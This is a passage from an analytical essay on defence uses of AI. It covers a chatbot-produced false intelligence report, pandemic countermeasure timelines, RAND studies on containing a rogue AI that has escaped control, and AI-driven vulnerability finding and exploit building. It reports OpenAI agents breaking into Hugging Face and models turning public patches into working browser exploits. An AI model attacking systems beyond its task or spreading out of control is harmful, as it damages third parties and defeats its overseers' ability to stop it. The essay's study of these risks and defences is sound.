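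After the chatbot reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo, the analyst used AI again to turn that conclusion into a standard intelligence report. This second step helps explain why trained officers believed it. Officers normally take a report in the standard format to mean that an analyst has weighed the sources and is prepared to stand behind the result. They learned to read it that way when people had to do that work to fill in the format. AI can produce the same headings and cautious official phrases in seconds without anyone weighing the sources.

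Formatting the chatbot's answer as a report did not change the chance that it was right, because this step kept true and false conclusions alike. If the chance was 1% when the chatbot answered, it was still 1% when the report reached commanders, even though the answer now looked like ordinary intelligence. The officers who passed the report on added no independent support either, unless they checked the claim against the cargo records.

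It isn't clear how the secret information reached the chatbot. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst supplied both the intercepted signals and the public information. In other accounts, including Ynetnews's, the system combined them itself. If the analyst chose the material, better training for analysts might help prevent a repeat, but if the software searched government databases and joined unrelated records, its developers would have to fix how it matches them.

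CNN couldn't establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The difference may matter less than it seems, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools were mostly "copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to Hindustan Times. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that nobody has said what checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation.

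CNN's account rests entirely on unnamed sources. Ynetnews reports that neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific branch of Special Operations Command, where the original intelligence came from, answered CNN's questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that Central Command did not immediately respond either. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. Many outlets have repeated the story, but they took it from CNN, so they don't independently confirm it.

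One of the sources told CNN that AI tools had produced similar false claims elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. Even a very low error rate would lead to more of them. If analysts asked a chatbot about 5,000 cargoes and it wrongly found weapon parts in 0.1% of them, they would have five false reports and perhaps no true ones. Veteran officials also said that AI was putting analysts under pressure to publish faster, and that younger colleagues might trust it too readily.

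A better procedure would be to give the original cargo records to someone who hadn't seen the chatbot's answer and ask them what the ship was carrying. Analysts could also look for evidence from another source, such as the port where workers loaded the cargo or the company that ordered it. In their reports, they could mark which conclusions came from a chatbot and link each one to the record behind it. A cargo ship takes days to cross an ocean, so the officials in 2026 should have had time for all of this, unlike Petrov, who had a few minutes to judge his alarm. They looked closely at their own alarm only when the operation was about to begin.

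## Whether defence systems could contain a pathogen or an uncontrolled AI

Officers stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship by giving an order, but an order can't stop an epidemic or an escaped AI. A pathogen or an AI can copy itself while people decide what to do, so defenders need a way to stop it as well as a warning.

### From the first sample to a protected population

Once a laboratory has a sample of a new virus, scientists read its genetic sequence, design a vaccine or treatment and test it. Manufacturers then mass-produce it and health workers give it to people. These steps can take very different amounts of time. Chinese scientists published the Covid virus's sequence around 10 January 2020, and Moderna and US government researchers had settled on a vaccine design by 13 January. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, and US regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December,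 340 days after the design was ready.

An AI system that produced the design instantly would therefore have saved about three days. It might save far more with an unfamiliar virus. Moderna could work quickly because scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses and already knew which protein to copy and how to keep it in the right shape. AI could do some of that groundwork for other families of virus before anybody falls ill.

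Vaccine testing depends on how the human body responds, which AI can't speed up. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes the trials behind the two vaccines that regulators authorised in December 2020. Volunteers received two doses, three or four weeks apart, and researchers then monitored them for about two months. This took about three months, plus the time needed to recruit people.

Researchers also have to wait for enough volunteers to catch the virus. Suppose a trial has 30,000 volunteers, half of whom receive a placebo, and needs about 150 infections to show whether the vaccine works. That takes a month if 1% of the placebo group catches the virus each month, but ten months if a lockdown has cut the rate to 0.1%. Researchers could get an answer sooner by deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers, but few people would accept that for a deadly virus with no treatment. AI could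 help by predicting which vaccine designs are likely to fail, so that researchers test fewer bad candidates, and where cases will rise, so that they can recruit volunteers there.

Drug discovery also combines fast computing with slow laboratory work. *A Structure-Based Computational Pipeline for Broad-Spectrum Antiviral Discovery* describes work from 2025 by ASAP, a consortium of more than 140 researchers in universities and industry who use AI and computational chemistry to look for drugs against whole families of viruses. They also needed laboratory data, including more than 1,100 crystal structures of an enzyme that the viruses behind Covid and MERS use to multiply, and more than 3,300 measurements of how well candidate molecules act on it.

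That data could give researchers a good start against a new coronavirus but would help much less with a virus from a family nobody had measured. ASAP aims to have drugs ready for clinical trials when an outbreak begins, so even if it succeeds, doctors will still have to run the trials.

### DARPA's 60-day target

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the Pentagon, has tried to shorten the whole process. A vaccine prompts the body to make its own antibodies, which takes weeks. DARPA's Pandemic Prevention Platform, or P3, aimed to find a good antibody in the blood of someone who had recovered, then give other people DNA or RNA instructions for making it. This would be a stopgap until a vaccine was ready, as IEEE EMBS's *From “ridiculous” DARPA challenge to COVID-19 prevention and treatment* explains.

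In *Removing the Viral Threat* (2017), DARPA said it wanted a treatment to be available to health workers within 60 days of identifying a virus, and to protect people within three days of a dose. The method had to work on any virus, including a new one. The teams would practise with five simulated outbreaks over four years, and in two of them they would not learn which pathogen it was until the 60 days began. DARPA (2018) added that each team would have to show in a small human trial that its product was safe.

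One team held an exercise with the Zika virus in January 2019. According to *Preparing for the pandemic that came*, an account by a member of the team, its five laboratories chose Zika partly because they weren't yet ready to run the whole process with viruses that need stricter containment. Only about 0.1% of the relevant immune cells in recovered patients were likely to make antibodies against Zika. Two days into the exercise, one of the two search methods had produced only noise. The team restarted that part and continued with the other.

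*Integrated pipeline for the accelerated discovery of antiviral antibody therapeutics* (Gilchuk, Bombardi and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team went from donors' blood to validated antibodies in 78 days, against a goal of 90 for the exercise. The team had spent hours planning couriers, data sharing and what to do if things went wrong, and found this nearly as valuable as the time spent on the science.

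Covid arrived about a year later, halfway through the programme. DARPA (2020) reports that all four groups found antibodies in less than 90 days, which had traditionally taken several years. AbCellera, a Canadian company, received a blood sample at the end of February and identified more than 1,000 candidate antibodies. It then worked with the drug company Eli Lilly to choose one, bamlanivimab, and prepare it for large-scale manufacture. US regulators authorised it on 9 November.

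| Task | Target | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zika exercise, from donors' blood to validated antibodies | Under 90 days | 78 days |
| Finding antibodies against Covid | Part of the 60 days | Under 90 days |
| Getting a Covid treatment to the point where doctors could use it | 60 days | Just over eight months |

The programme made discovery much faster but missed its overall target by a factor of about four. Bamlanivimab was also a conventional antibody that had to be produced in living cells, and regulators allowed it only for treating people who were already ill. In April 2021 they withdrew permission to use it alone because too many new variants could resist it.

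A team without DARPA's preparation found an antibody almost as quickly. *Fast-Track Discovery of SARS-CoV-2-Neutralizing Antibodies from Human B Cells* reports that the team took two and a half months, in a laboratory that hadn't been set up for a pandemic. They spent the first month obtaining ethical approval, recruiting more than 200 volunteers, collecting blood from 12 donors and developing a test. They could have saved some of that month without any AI by arranging the approval and a list of donors in advance. They estimated that getting from discovery to a patient's bedside would take about ten months.

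Even a treatment that met the 60-day target would come too late for a fast outbreak. Suppose 100 people are infected when the 60 days begin. If cases double every three days, about 100 million people will be infected by the end. If masks, air filters and quarantine slow the doubling to once every 20 days, there will be only 800. If the treatment took eight months, as bamlanivimab did, even the slower outbreak would grow to more than 600,000 cases.

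AZoLifeSciences' *DNA Cassettes Enable Long-Lasting Antibody Production Directly Inside Patients* (2025) reports on a later trial of the DNA method, funded by DARPA and the Pentagon's chemical and biological defence office. Researchers gave people DNA instructions for two antibodies against the Covid virus. They found both antibodies in every participant they could assess, and the antibodies lasted more than a year, although DARPA had expected weeks or months. Longer protection means fewer repeat doses, but it might also make the treatment harder to stop if an antibody caused harm.

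*Safety and pharmacokinetics of SARS-CoV-2 DNA-encoded monoclonal antibodies in healthy adults* (2025), the report of the trial, suggests that the method may work without refrigerated transport, which would help in places with few freezers. But the trial measured safety and antibody levels in healthy adults, and didn't test whether the antibodies prevent illness. The report came out in December 2025, more than eight years after DARPA launched P3.

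### Factories, contracts and the armed forces

Defence money supported vaccine research long before the pandemic. DARPA's *Adept/P3* says that the agency began investing in DNA and RNA vaccines in 2011 and that Moderna was one of its contractors. DARPA also claims that its funding led to the first human trial of an RNA vaccine, in 2019, but the German company CureVac had begun testing an RNA rabies vaccine in people in 2013.

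In spring 2020 the US health and defence departments set up Operation Warp Speed to get Covid vaccines sooner. Vaccines traditionally take about ten years or longer to develop. Warp Speed companies ran trial phases at the same time or combined them, and started large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. They still did the early safety tests. The government carried much of the financial risk, and the two departments had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020.

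Factories still ran short of supplies and staff. Staff at one vaccine plant told GAO that they were waiting 4 to 12 weeks for items that used to arrive within a week. By December 2020 officials had given priority to 18 supply contracts under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers'. The Army Corps of Engineers supervised construction at vaccine plants. Warp Speed also asked for 16 defence staff to do quality control at two plants until the companies could hire their own, and worked with the State Department to speed up visas for foreign technicians.

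Little of this work required AI, though officials planned where to send doses using Tiberius, a data platform from Palantir, the company behind Maven. Software like this can reduce waste and delay, but it can't make up for a shortage of vaccine.

Operation Warp Speed aimed for 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. By 31 January, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of the 200 million due by the end of March, and nearly 450,000 Americans had died of Covid. GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) reports that by September 2021 the government had acquired more than 673 million doses, enough for 373 million people, which is more than the US population. By then, about 20 months had passed since scientists published the virus's sequence.

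It is hard to say how much of the speed was due to the defence department, but a large military role was not essential for an early start. Britain, with a mainly civilian taskforce, gave its first doses on 8 December 2020, six days before the United States. The engineers, inspectors and priority contracts probably mattered more for making hundreds of millions of doses than for starting early.

### How long it takes to trace an AI attack

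Before defenders can contain an uncontrolled AI, they have to find out what is attacking them and whose computers it is running on. An incident in July 2026 shows that this can take days. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them. These dates come from OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage, both from August 2026.

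OpenAI therefore identified the probable attacker nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. The circumstances were quite favourable, because the victim noticed the attack and made it public, and the company responsible could examine its own records and stop its own agents. Tracing an AI through computers in several countries, some with uncooperative owners, would probably take longer. One incident can't show what delay is typical, but even nine days could be too long. If an escaped agent doubled its copies every day, one copy would become 512 in that time.

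*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND, an American research organisation, ran four times to test how officials might respond to a worldwide cyberattack. Participants played the president's senior security advisers. They wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. For example, sharing technical information with China could help against an AI, but would be a serious mistake if China were the attacker.

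RAND reports that about a week into the scenario, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through the world's computer systems. The organisers chose that delay, so its similarity to the Hugging Face case is a coincidence. Many participants thought that the United States lacked the capabilities to respond and that an AI which had spread so far might be nearly impossible to stop. They wanted faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, infrastructure that could withstand more damage, and a detailed plan written before the crisis.

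### RAND's three global options

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers what the United States could do in an even worse case, where an AI outside human control has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens an imminent catastrophe. He looks only at technical options that could work worldwide and that the country might be able to use alone and at short notice.

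| Option | Intended effect | Why it might fail | Side effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploding nuclear weapons at high altitude | An electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics and power supplies the AI needs | Buildings would protect computers to an unknown degree, and the AI might recover from backups | Severe damage to power and communications, and a risk of nuclear retaliation |
| Shutting down the internet | The AI can no longer spread or coordinate its copies | The internet has no single off switch, and a capable AI might find other routes | Disruption of banking, public safety and other essential services |
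| Releasing specialised AI tools | The tools compete with the AI for computing power or remove it | Nobody has shown that such tools could beat a capable AI | The tools could escape control themselves |

Vermeer is most sceptical of the electromagnetic pulse. Other governments, even those friendly to the United States, could easily mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war. The pulse might also hurt people more than the AI, because people would need electricity and communications to keep fighting the AI. Nobody could measure the effect on real data centres without trying it.

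An internet shutdown would at best contain the AI. Copies would remain on the computers it had already reached, and people would have to organise their removal without the internet. Some of the methods Vermeer considers disrupt services designed for human users, which an AI might not need.

He thinks specialised AI tools are more likely to work, but still speculative. A tool under tight human control may be too limited to beat a less restricted opponent, but giving it enough freedom to win may make it a new danger. Its operators could openly give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from many scattered machines. This advantage could make up for the restrictions if extra computing power makes a tool much more capable.

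Vermeer thinks that even if governments combined the options, this might not be enough. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that countries should plan and coordinate in advance, and that preventing a crisis is especially important.

His pessimism comes partly from the limits he set on the study. He left out less damaging measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres and isolating parts of a network, though he thinks they are probably essential to any wider strategy. He also assumed that governments would have no time to start negotiating with each other. The study is preliminary and includes no experiments. It gives good reason to doubt that the United States has a last resort, but it doesn't rule out stopping an AI that is still on a few known machines.

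Another RAND paper is more optimistic. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* describes it as predicting that people can design "practical safeguards" to protect American infrastructure from a future superintelligence. Such safeguards would also make it easier to shut down the internet, because officials could disconnect it with much less harm if hospitals and power stations could run for a month without it. But engineers can test the safeguards only against present AI systems, and a superintelligence might find weaknesses that these systems miss.

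### What has to be ready before the alarm

Although a virus and an uncontrolled AI are very different, containing either one requires physical equipment and legal authority that are already in place. Lacking these can cause longer delays than slow analysis. Analysis still matters, especially when nobody knows who is behind a cyberattack or how an unfamiliar virus works.

For a virus, the physical preparations include spare factory capacity, trained staff, stocks of scarce chemicals, and masks and filters to slow the spread while doctors test a treatment. For an AI, they include backups it can't reach, spare equipment and tested ways of disconnecting a data centre. Defence bodies could pay for much of this and practise using it.

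Regulators already have a procedure for authorising vaccines in an emergency, and the Defense Production Act gave officials power over supplies. The equivalent legal powers over AI are less clear, especially if the system's owner objects. otto.barten and Martin point out that owners might not believe their AI is dangerous, or might even want it to take control. In that case perhaps only the police could intervene, and they would have no grounds to act against an AI that gained power legally. Governments could loosen the rules for defenders, but the looser rules could threaten people or make their lives worse.

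Few experts surveyed in early 2025 expected such laws soon. For RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, 24 American specialists assessed 11 types of legal and policy measure over three rounds. They had limited optimism about most of them and grew more sceptical during the study. The findings suggested that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term. The study predates the Hugging Face attack, which may have changed some of their views.

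Preparations can also disappear after an emergency. The health and defence departments dissolved their vaccine partnership at the end of 2021. The health department had assessed its staffing needs, but GAO found that it hadn't dealt with the loss of defence officials with specialised skills. The department rejected GAO's staffing recommendation, which GAO maintained. A team trained to shut down data centres could lose its skills in the same way if several years passed without an incident.

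## Whether the vulnerable period would become shorter

Preparing for a catastrophe can take years, and people remain exposed until the work is finished. Supporters of defence AI expect it to provide protection sooner. Critics think defence AI programmes could make each year until then more dangerous, for example by alarming rival states. A short formula can be used to compare the two effects.

### How risk adds up over time

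Call the yearly risk of catastrophe the hazard, *h*, and suppose it stays the same throughout a vulnerable period of *T* years. Divide the period into *n* short steps. The chance of getting through one step safely is 1 − *hT*/*n*, and the chance of getting through all of them is that number raised to the power *n*. As the steps get shorter, the result approaches exp(−*hT*), which means 2.718… raised to the power −*hT*. The chance of a catastrophe at some point in the period is therefore

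*P* = 1 − exp(−*hT*)

The numbers below are only illustrative.

| Case | Hazard per year | Length of period | *hT* | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No programme | 1% | 20 years | 0.20 | 18% |
| Half the period | 1% | 10 years | 0.10 | 9.5% |
| Half the hazard | 0.5% | 20 years | 0.10 | 9.5% |
| A shorter but more dangerous period | 1.5% | 15 years | 0.225 | 20% |

The overall risk depends only on the length of the period multiplied by the hazard, so halving either one has the same effect. The programme in the last row brings protection forward by five years but still leaves people worse off than if it had never started.

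Suppose a programme shortens the period by a share *s* and raises the hazard by a share *r*. It multiplies *hT* by (1 − *s*)(1 + *r*), so it reduces the risk only if that number is below 1, which means

*r* < *s* ÷ (1 − *s*)

A programme that shortens the vulnerable period by 25% reduces the total risk only if the annual hazard rises by less than a third, here from 1% to less than 1.33%. That limit is about 11% if the programme shortens the period by 10%, and 100% if it halves the period.

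The condition does not depend on the size of the yearly risk. Two people who put that risk at 0.1% and 2% can still agree on whether a programme is worthwhile, provided they agree on the proportion by which it would change the risk. That proportion is also hard to estimate, but it is a narrower point of disagreement.

### What a constant hazard leaves out

Real hazards change from year to year, so *hT* becomes the sum of the yearly hazards, and it matters which years the programme removes. Suppose the hazard is 2.5% in each of the first five years, because an attacker is waiting for the technology, and 0.5% in each of the other fifteen. The total is still 0.20, but removing the last five years subtracts only 0.025, so the programme reduces the total only if it raises the remaining hazard by less than 14%. If the dangerous years come at the end, removing them subtracts 0.125, and the programme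 can more than double the hazard in the earlier years and still reduce the total.

The hazard that the programme adds can also outlast the vulnerable period. Shortening the period by five years, at a hazard of 1% a year, removes 0.05 from the total. If the programme leaves behind a rivalry that adds 0.1% a year, fifty years of that rivalry would cancel the gain.

The programme may also fail. If it has an even chance of shortening the period by a quarter and otherwise doesn't shorten it, but adds the extra hazard either way, the break-even increase in hazard falls from 33% to about 14%. The three cancelled or suspended replacements for BioWatch suggest that an even chance isn't too pessimistic. The formula also assumes that protection arrives all at once, but vaccines and software updates reach some people long before others.

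### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Nobody can measure how a programme changes a 20-year vulnerable period, but software goes through thousands of smaller ones. Each starts when somebody is able to exploit a flaw, and ends on each computer when the owner installs a fix. Companies and researchers record many of these dates. The records are evidence about how fast attackers and defenders move, but not about the size of the hazard, because few software flaws threaten civilisation.

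DARPA and ARPA-H, a US health research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams had to build systems to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Seven of 42 entrants reached the final in August 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a final with 48 scored challenges based on 24 real software projects, including Wireshark, a network-analysis program with 4.9 million lines of code. The organisers planted 63 flaws. They invented most of them, basing them on old flaws, so that the language models couldn't have seen the answers in training. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models, and its system then ran by itself for about 143 hours.

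A system first had to prove that a flaw existed by producing an input that made the program crash or misbehave. Most teams combined fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs and checks for crashes, with language models. A language model can read the code, work out what kind of file or message the program accepts, and write an input likely to reach a suspicious part. The system then wrote a patch (a repair to the code), rebuilt the program, and checked that the harmful input no longer caused the fault. Nearly all the teams also ran the project's own tests. A patch earned up to six points and a proof up to two. Late answers earned less, and inaccurate teams lost points.

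In the final, the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the shares were 37% and 25%. Teams submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes. They also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 just after the final, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the teams had patched 12.

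DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the cost of a successful task at $152. A task could be a proof, a patch, a judgement on somebody else's bug report, or a bundle linking these, so the figure is not the price of a repair. The seven teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. A single team would probably have spent less, since the seven were duplicating each other's work.

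The patches were also less reliable than the automatic checks suggested. Experts who read the more accurate teams' patches judged 16–21% of them wrong. Zhang and colleagues also tried two simpler coding agents on the same flaws, and 38% and 46% of the patches that passed every automatic check were wrong. Some of the agents' patches stopped the crash without removing its cause, or closed one route to the flaw and left another open. Others changed what the program did. One patch to an image library, for instance, produced the wrong colours along the edges of pictures. The agents cost $120 and $222 to run, but checking each one's patches took a person-week of expert time, which would normally cost far more.

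Adoption was harder still, because the finalists' systems ran on large cloud clusters with a budget of hundreds of dollars per challenge, while a volunteer who maintains a small software library may have one laptop. Three of the seven systems had severe stability problems during the final. Two probably stalled because Wireshark's compiled files needed about a terabyte of disk, and the third stopped working when its main scheduling computer ran out of memory. The top three teams won $8.5 million, and DARPA and ARPA-H set aside another $1.4 million for teams that got the technology into real infrastructure software.

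### Giving defenders the strongest models first

Eight months after the final, a general-purpose model had become the main tool. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it calls the first AI model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, through a scheme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic, reports that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

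OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. Both companies require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Glasswing's 10,000 flaws can't be fairly compared with the 25 from DARPA's final, because many organisations worked on Glasswing for months and the final lasted six days. The two results still help in judging what a defence programme adds. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the finalists' advantage over plain fuzzing to language models, which commercial companies supplied. DARPA paid for the engineering around the models, tested it under realistic conditions and had the teams release their systems publicly, so attackers can download them too. Better models would have arrived without DARPA, so its programme probably brought the protection forward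 by less than the scores suggest.

### Estimating the head start

Restricting access to a model gives defenders a head start, which ends when attackers get an equally capable one. That is most likely to be an open-weight model, whose internal numbers (weights) anybody can download. A company can monitor how people use a model on its own servers and ban those who misuse it. It can't do either with a downloaded copy, and users can also undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

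In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each open-weight model with the closed model that had the most similar results, and defines the lag as the time between their release dates. AISI used 70 short tasks, such as taking an unfamiliar program apart, and simulated company networks that a model had to break into step by step. The lag was 4–7 months, compared with 6–10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

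Other tests give similar figures:

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
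| ExploitBench, run by Anthropic | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Nearly 5 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | The best closed models of early 2026 | 6–7 months |

The third row comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and the last comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI. Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI, makes both GLM models.

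The ExploitBench row matters most because it compares GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic had held back. The test uses flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference that small could easily be chance. On 14 August Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened the model's safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). If Z.ai kept to that, anyone could download GLM-5.3 from about 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced Glasswing.

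Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of Z.ai's models. CAISI has no such reason, and it also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks. But one benchmark can't show that two models are equally good at everything an attacker needs, and Epoch AI's longer estimate of the lag suggests that GLM-5.3 may still be somewhat behind. The lag also varies between developers. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found in July that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, did significantly worse than the newest closed models.

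A reasonable estimate is therefore that Glasswing gave its members a head start of about five months. Organisations outside the scheme had no head start of their own and depended on software makers to pass on the repairs. The estimate assumes that no hostile government had already built or stolen a comparable model.

The next head start may not last any longer. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which AISI gave models a simulated company network with modern protections and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6 Astra typically needed 43 hours and $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15 hours and $168. The network had no human defenders, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the network's set-up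 gave them an easier starting point than intended. A well-run company would be harder to attack, but if the lag remains at seven months or less, an open-weight model with similar abilities will be available by about July 2027.

### From a discovered flaw to an installed repair

Defenders benefit from a head start only if flaws are found and patches are written and installed before it ends. Suppose attackers get an equivalent model after five months. A defender finds a flaw after two months, the software's maker takes one month to write and publish a patch, and customers take up to six more to install it. The last customers are protected after nine months, four months after attackers get the model. Halving the time taken to find the flaw would reduce this exposure to three months, while halving the installation time instead would reduce it to one.

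AI has mainly sped up the early steps. At Zhang and colleagues' rate of roughly 55 patches per person-week, a team of 40 experts could check 10,000 patches in less than five weeks. Real flaws would take longer to check than planted ones with known answers. Even so, the larger obstacle seems to be getting thousands of separate software makers to release updates and millions of owners to install them. In the Polish case, every router stayed vulnerable until its owner updated it.

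Publishing a patch also gives attackers information, because they can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this on the Firefox browser in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. Mozilla adds security fixes to Firefox's public source code before it sends the update to users, and the time between the two is called the patch gap.

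The Epoch AI researchers gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, simple tools and everything public up to the day of that version's release. They told it to look for fixes that users hadn't yet received. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains that Mozilla describes such fixes as ordinary improvements, so the model had to work out which ones concerned security. It then had to build a web page that would copy a file from any visitor's computer without the visitor clicking anything.

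According to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), GLM-5.3 developed working attacks on all six Firefox versions current between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours to develop and used about $1,000 of computing. All six also relied on an unpublished flaw to escape from the isolated process in which Firefox displays web pages, and the model rediscovered this flaw each time. After the researchers reported the flaw, Mozilla fixed it in the version of 27 October. The same approach failed against Chrome, although the researchers spent about $100,000 on it.

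Chrome users who update late are less safe than that failure suggests. Anthropic gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 public information about one recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw, and the model combined them into a working attack. Kumari reports that this took eight hours, $20.40 and 20 minutes of a person's attention. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview built eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, even though the source code is secret.

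Since August, the head start on a newly published patch has often been a day or two instead of five months. Suppose attackers have a 0.5% chance each month of exploiting a hidden flaw in one owner's computer, and the owner will replace the software in 24 months. The risk formula gives a total risk of 11%. Publishing a patch shortens the vulnerable period but raises the monthly chance, say to 5%, until the owner installs it. An owner who takes one month to install it has a total risk of 5%. One who takes three months has a risk of 14%, which is worse than if nobody had found the flaw. At 2.4 months, the risk is the same as if the flaw had stayed hidden.

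But attackers can also use the new models to look for hidden flaws. If that raises the monthly hazard of an unrepaired flaw from 0.5% to 2%, the 24-month risk becomes 38%, and publishing the patch helps anyone who installs it within about nine and a half months. These hazards are invented, but they show why leaving flaws alone doesn't protect defenders once attackers have comparable tools. They also show that the benefit of publishing a patch depends heavily on how soon the owner installs it. Software makers can help by shortening the patch gap and installing updates automatically. They can also avoid publishing repairs together if an attacker could combine the flaws.

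### Whether the head start made a difference

In October 2026, about two months after Z.ai released GLM-5.3, developers disclosed an unusual number of critical flaws in widely used software. Some people called it "Black October". Nathan Lambert, who writes about open-weight models, had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He expected more attacks, but thought they would accelerate an existing problem rather than suddenly increase the risk.

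If Lambert is right, the head start prevented less harm than Anthropic's warnings implied. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he largely keeps to this view but is less comfortable with it. He doubts that "fine" is the right word for an expensive period in which the whole industry has to change how it works. He also points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Someone using the Firefox attack, for example, still has to get people to visit the web page.

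October's disclosures may mean that defenders were finding and repairing flaws faster, which was Glasswing's purpose, or that attackers had begun to catch up. The lack of a disaster before then could mean that the danger was exaggerated, or that five months of repairs had removed the worst flaws. Researchers could begin to tell these explanations apart by comparing the number of successful attacks on software that Glasswing members had examined with the number on similar software that they hadn't.

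It is also unclear whether the vulnerable period will end. Lambert expects the number of newly found flaws to rise steeply and level off only after a long time. If old software contains a limited stock of serious flaws and developers add new ones slowly, defenders will eventually get ahead of attackers. But if each generation of models finds kinds of flaw that the previous one missed, every release will start a new vulnerable period. The failed attempts on Chrome offer some support for the first possibility, since they suggest that heavily defended software can withstand at least one capable model. AISI's results on a simulated network support the second, because a newer generation of models broke protections that had stopped an older one.

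### Head starts and defence procurement

Software makers can repair a flaw in days, while defence ministries often plan over decades. Besides the Columbia-class submarine, Generous and colleagues cite the F-35 fighter and the replacement for the Minuteman III missile as examples. The table compares several delivery times with a head start of 4–7 months.

| Project | Time to deliver | Number of head starts that would pass |
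| --- | --- | --- |
| The Pentagon's target for adopting a new commercial model | 30 days | Less than a quarter of one |
| FireNet, the fire-mapping software | About 1 year | 2–3 |
| DART, the asteroid-deflection test | At least 6 years | 10–18 |
| A modest change to a nuclear warhead | About 10 years | 17–30 |
| The first Columbia-class submarine | 11 years | 19–33 |

AISI warns that the lag it measured applies only to cyber tasks, and submarines aren't meant to stop cyberattacks. Nobody has a comparable measurement for engineered pandemics. Comparing the lag with the time a refit takes matters when AI weakens equipment that a defence ministry already owns. If a new method made submarines easy to find, an adversary might copy it within months, while refitting the fleet would take years. Generous and colleagues add that it is unclear whether any credible change to existing systems would protect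 them against weaknesses that AI finds.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think the time between a powerful AI system's creation and its widespread use may be long enough for laboratories to study what adversaries might do with it and give officials a useful warning. With five months' warning, officials could order software updates, restrict exports or hand out stockpiled equipment, but they couldn't build a factory. The small changes in timing that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt value can therefore make protection arrive before the threat much more easily for software than for anything that has to be built in a shipyard.

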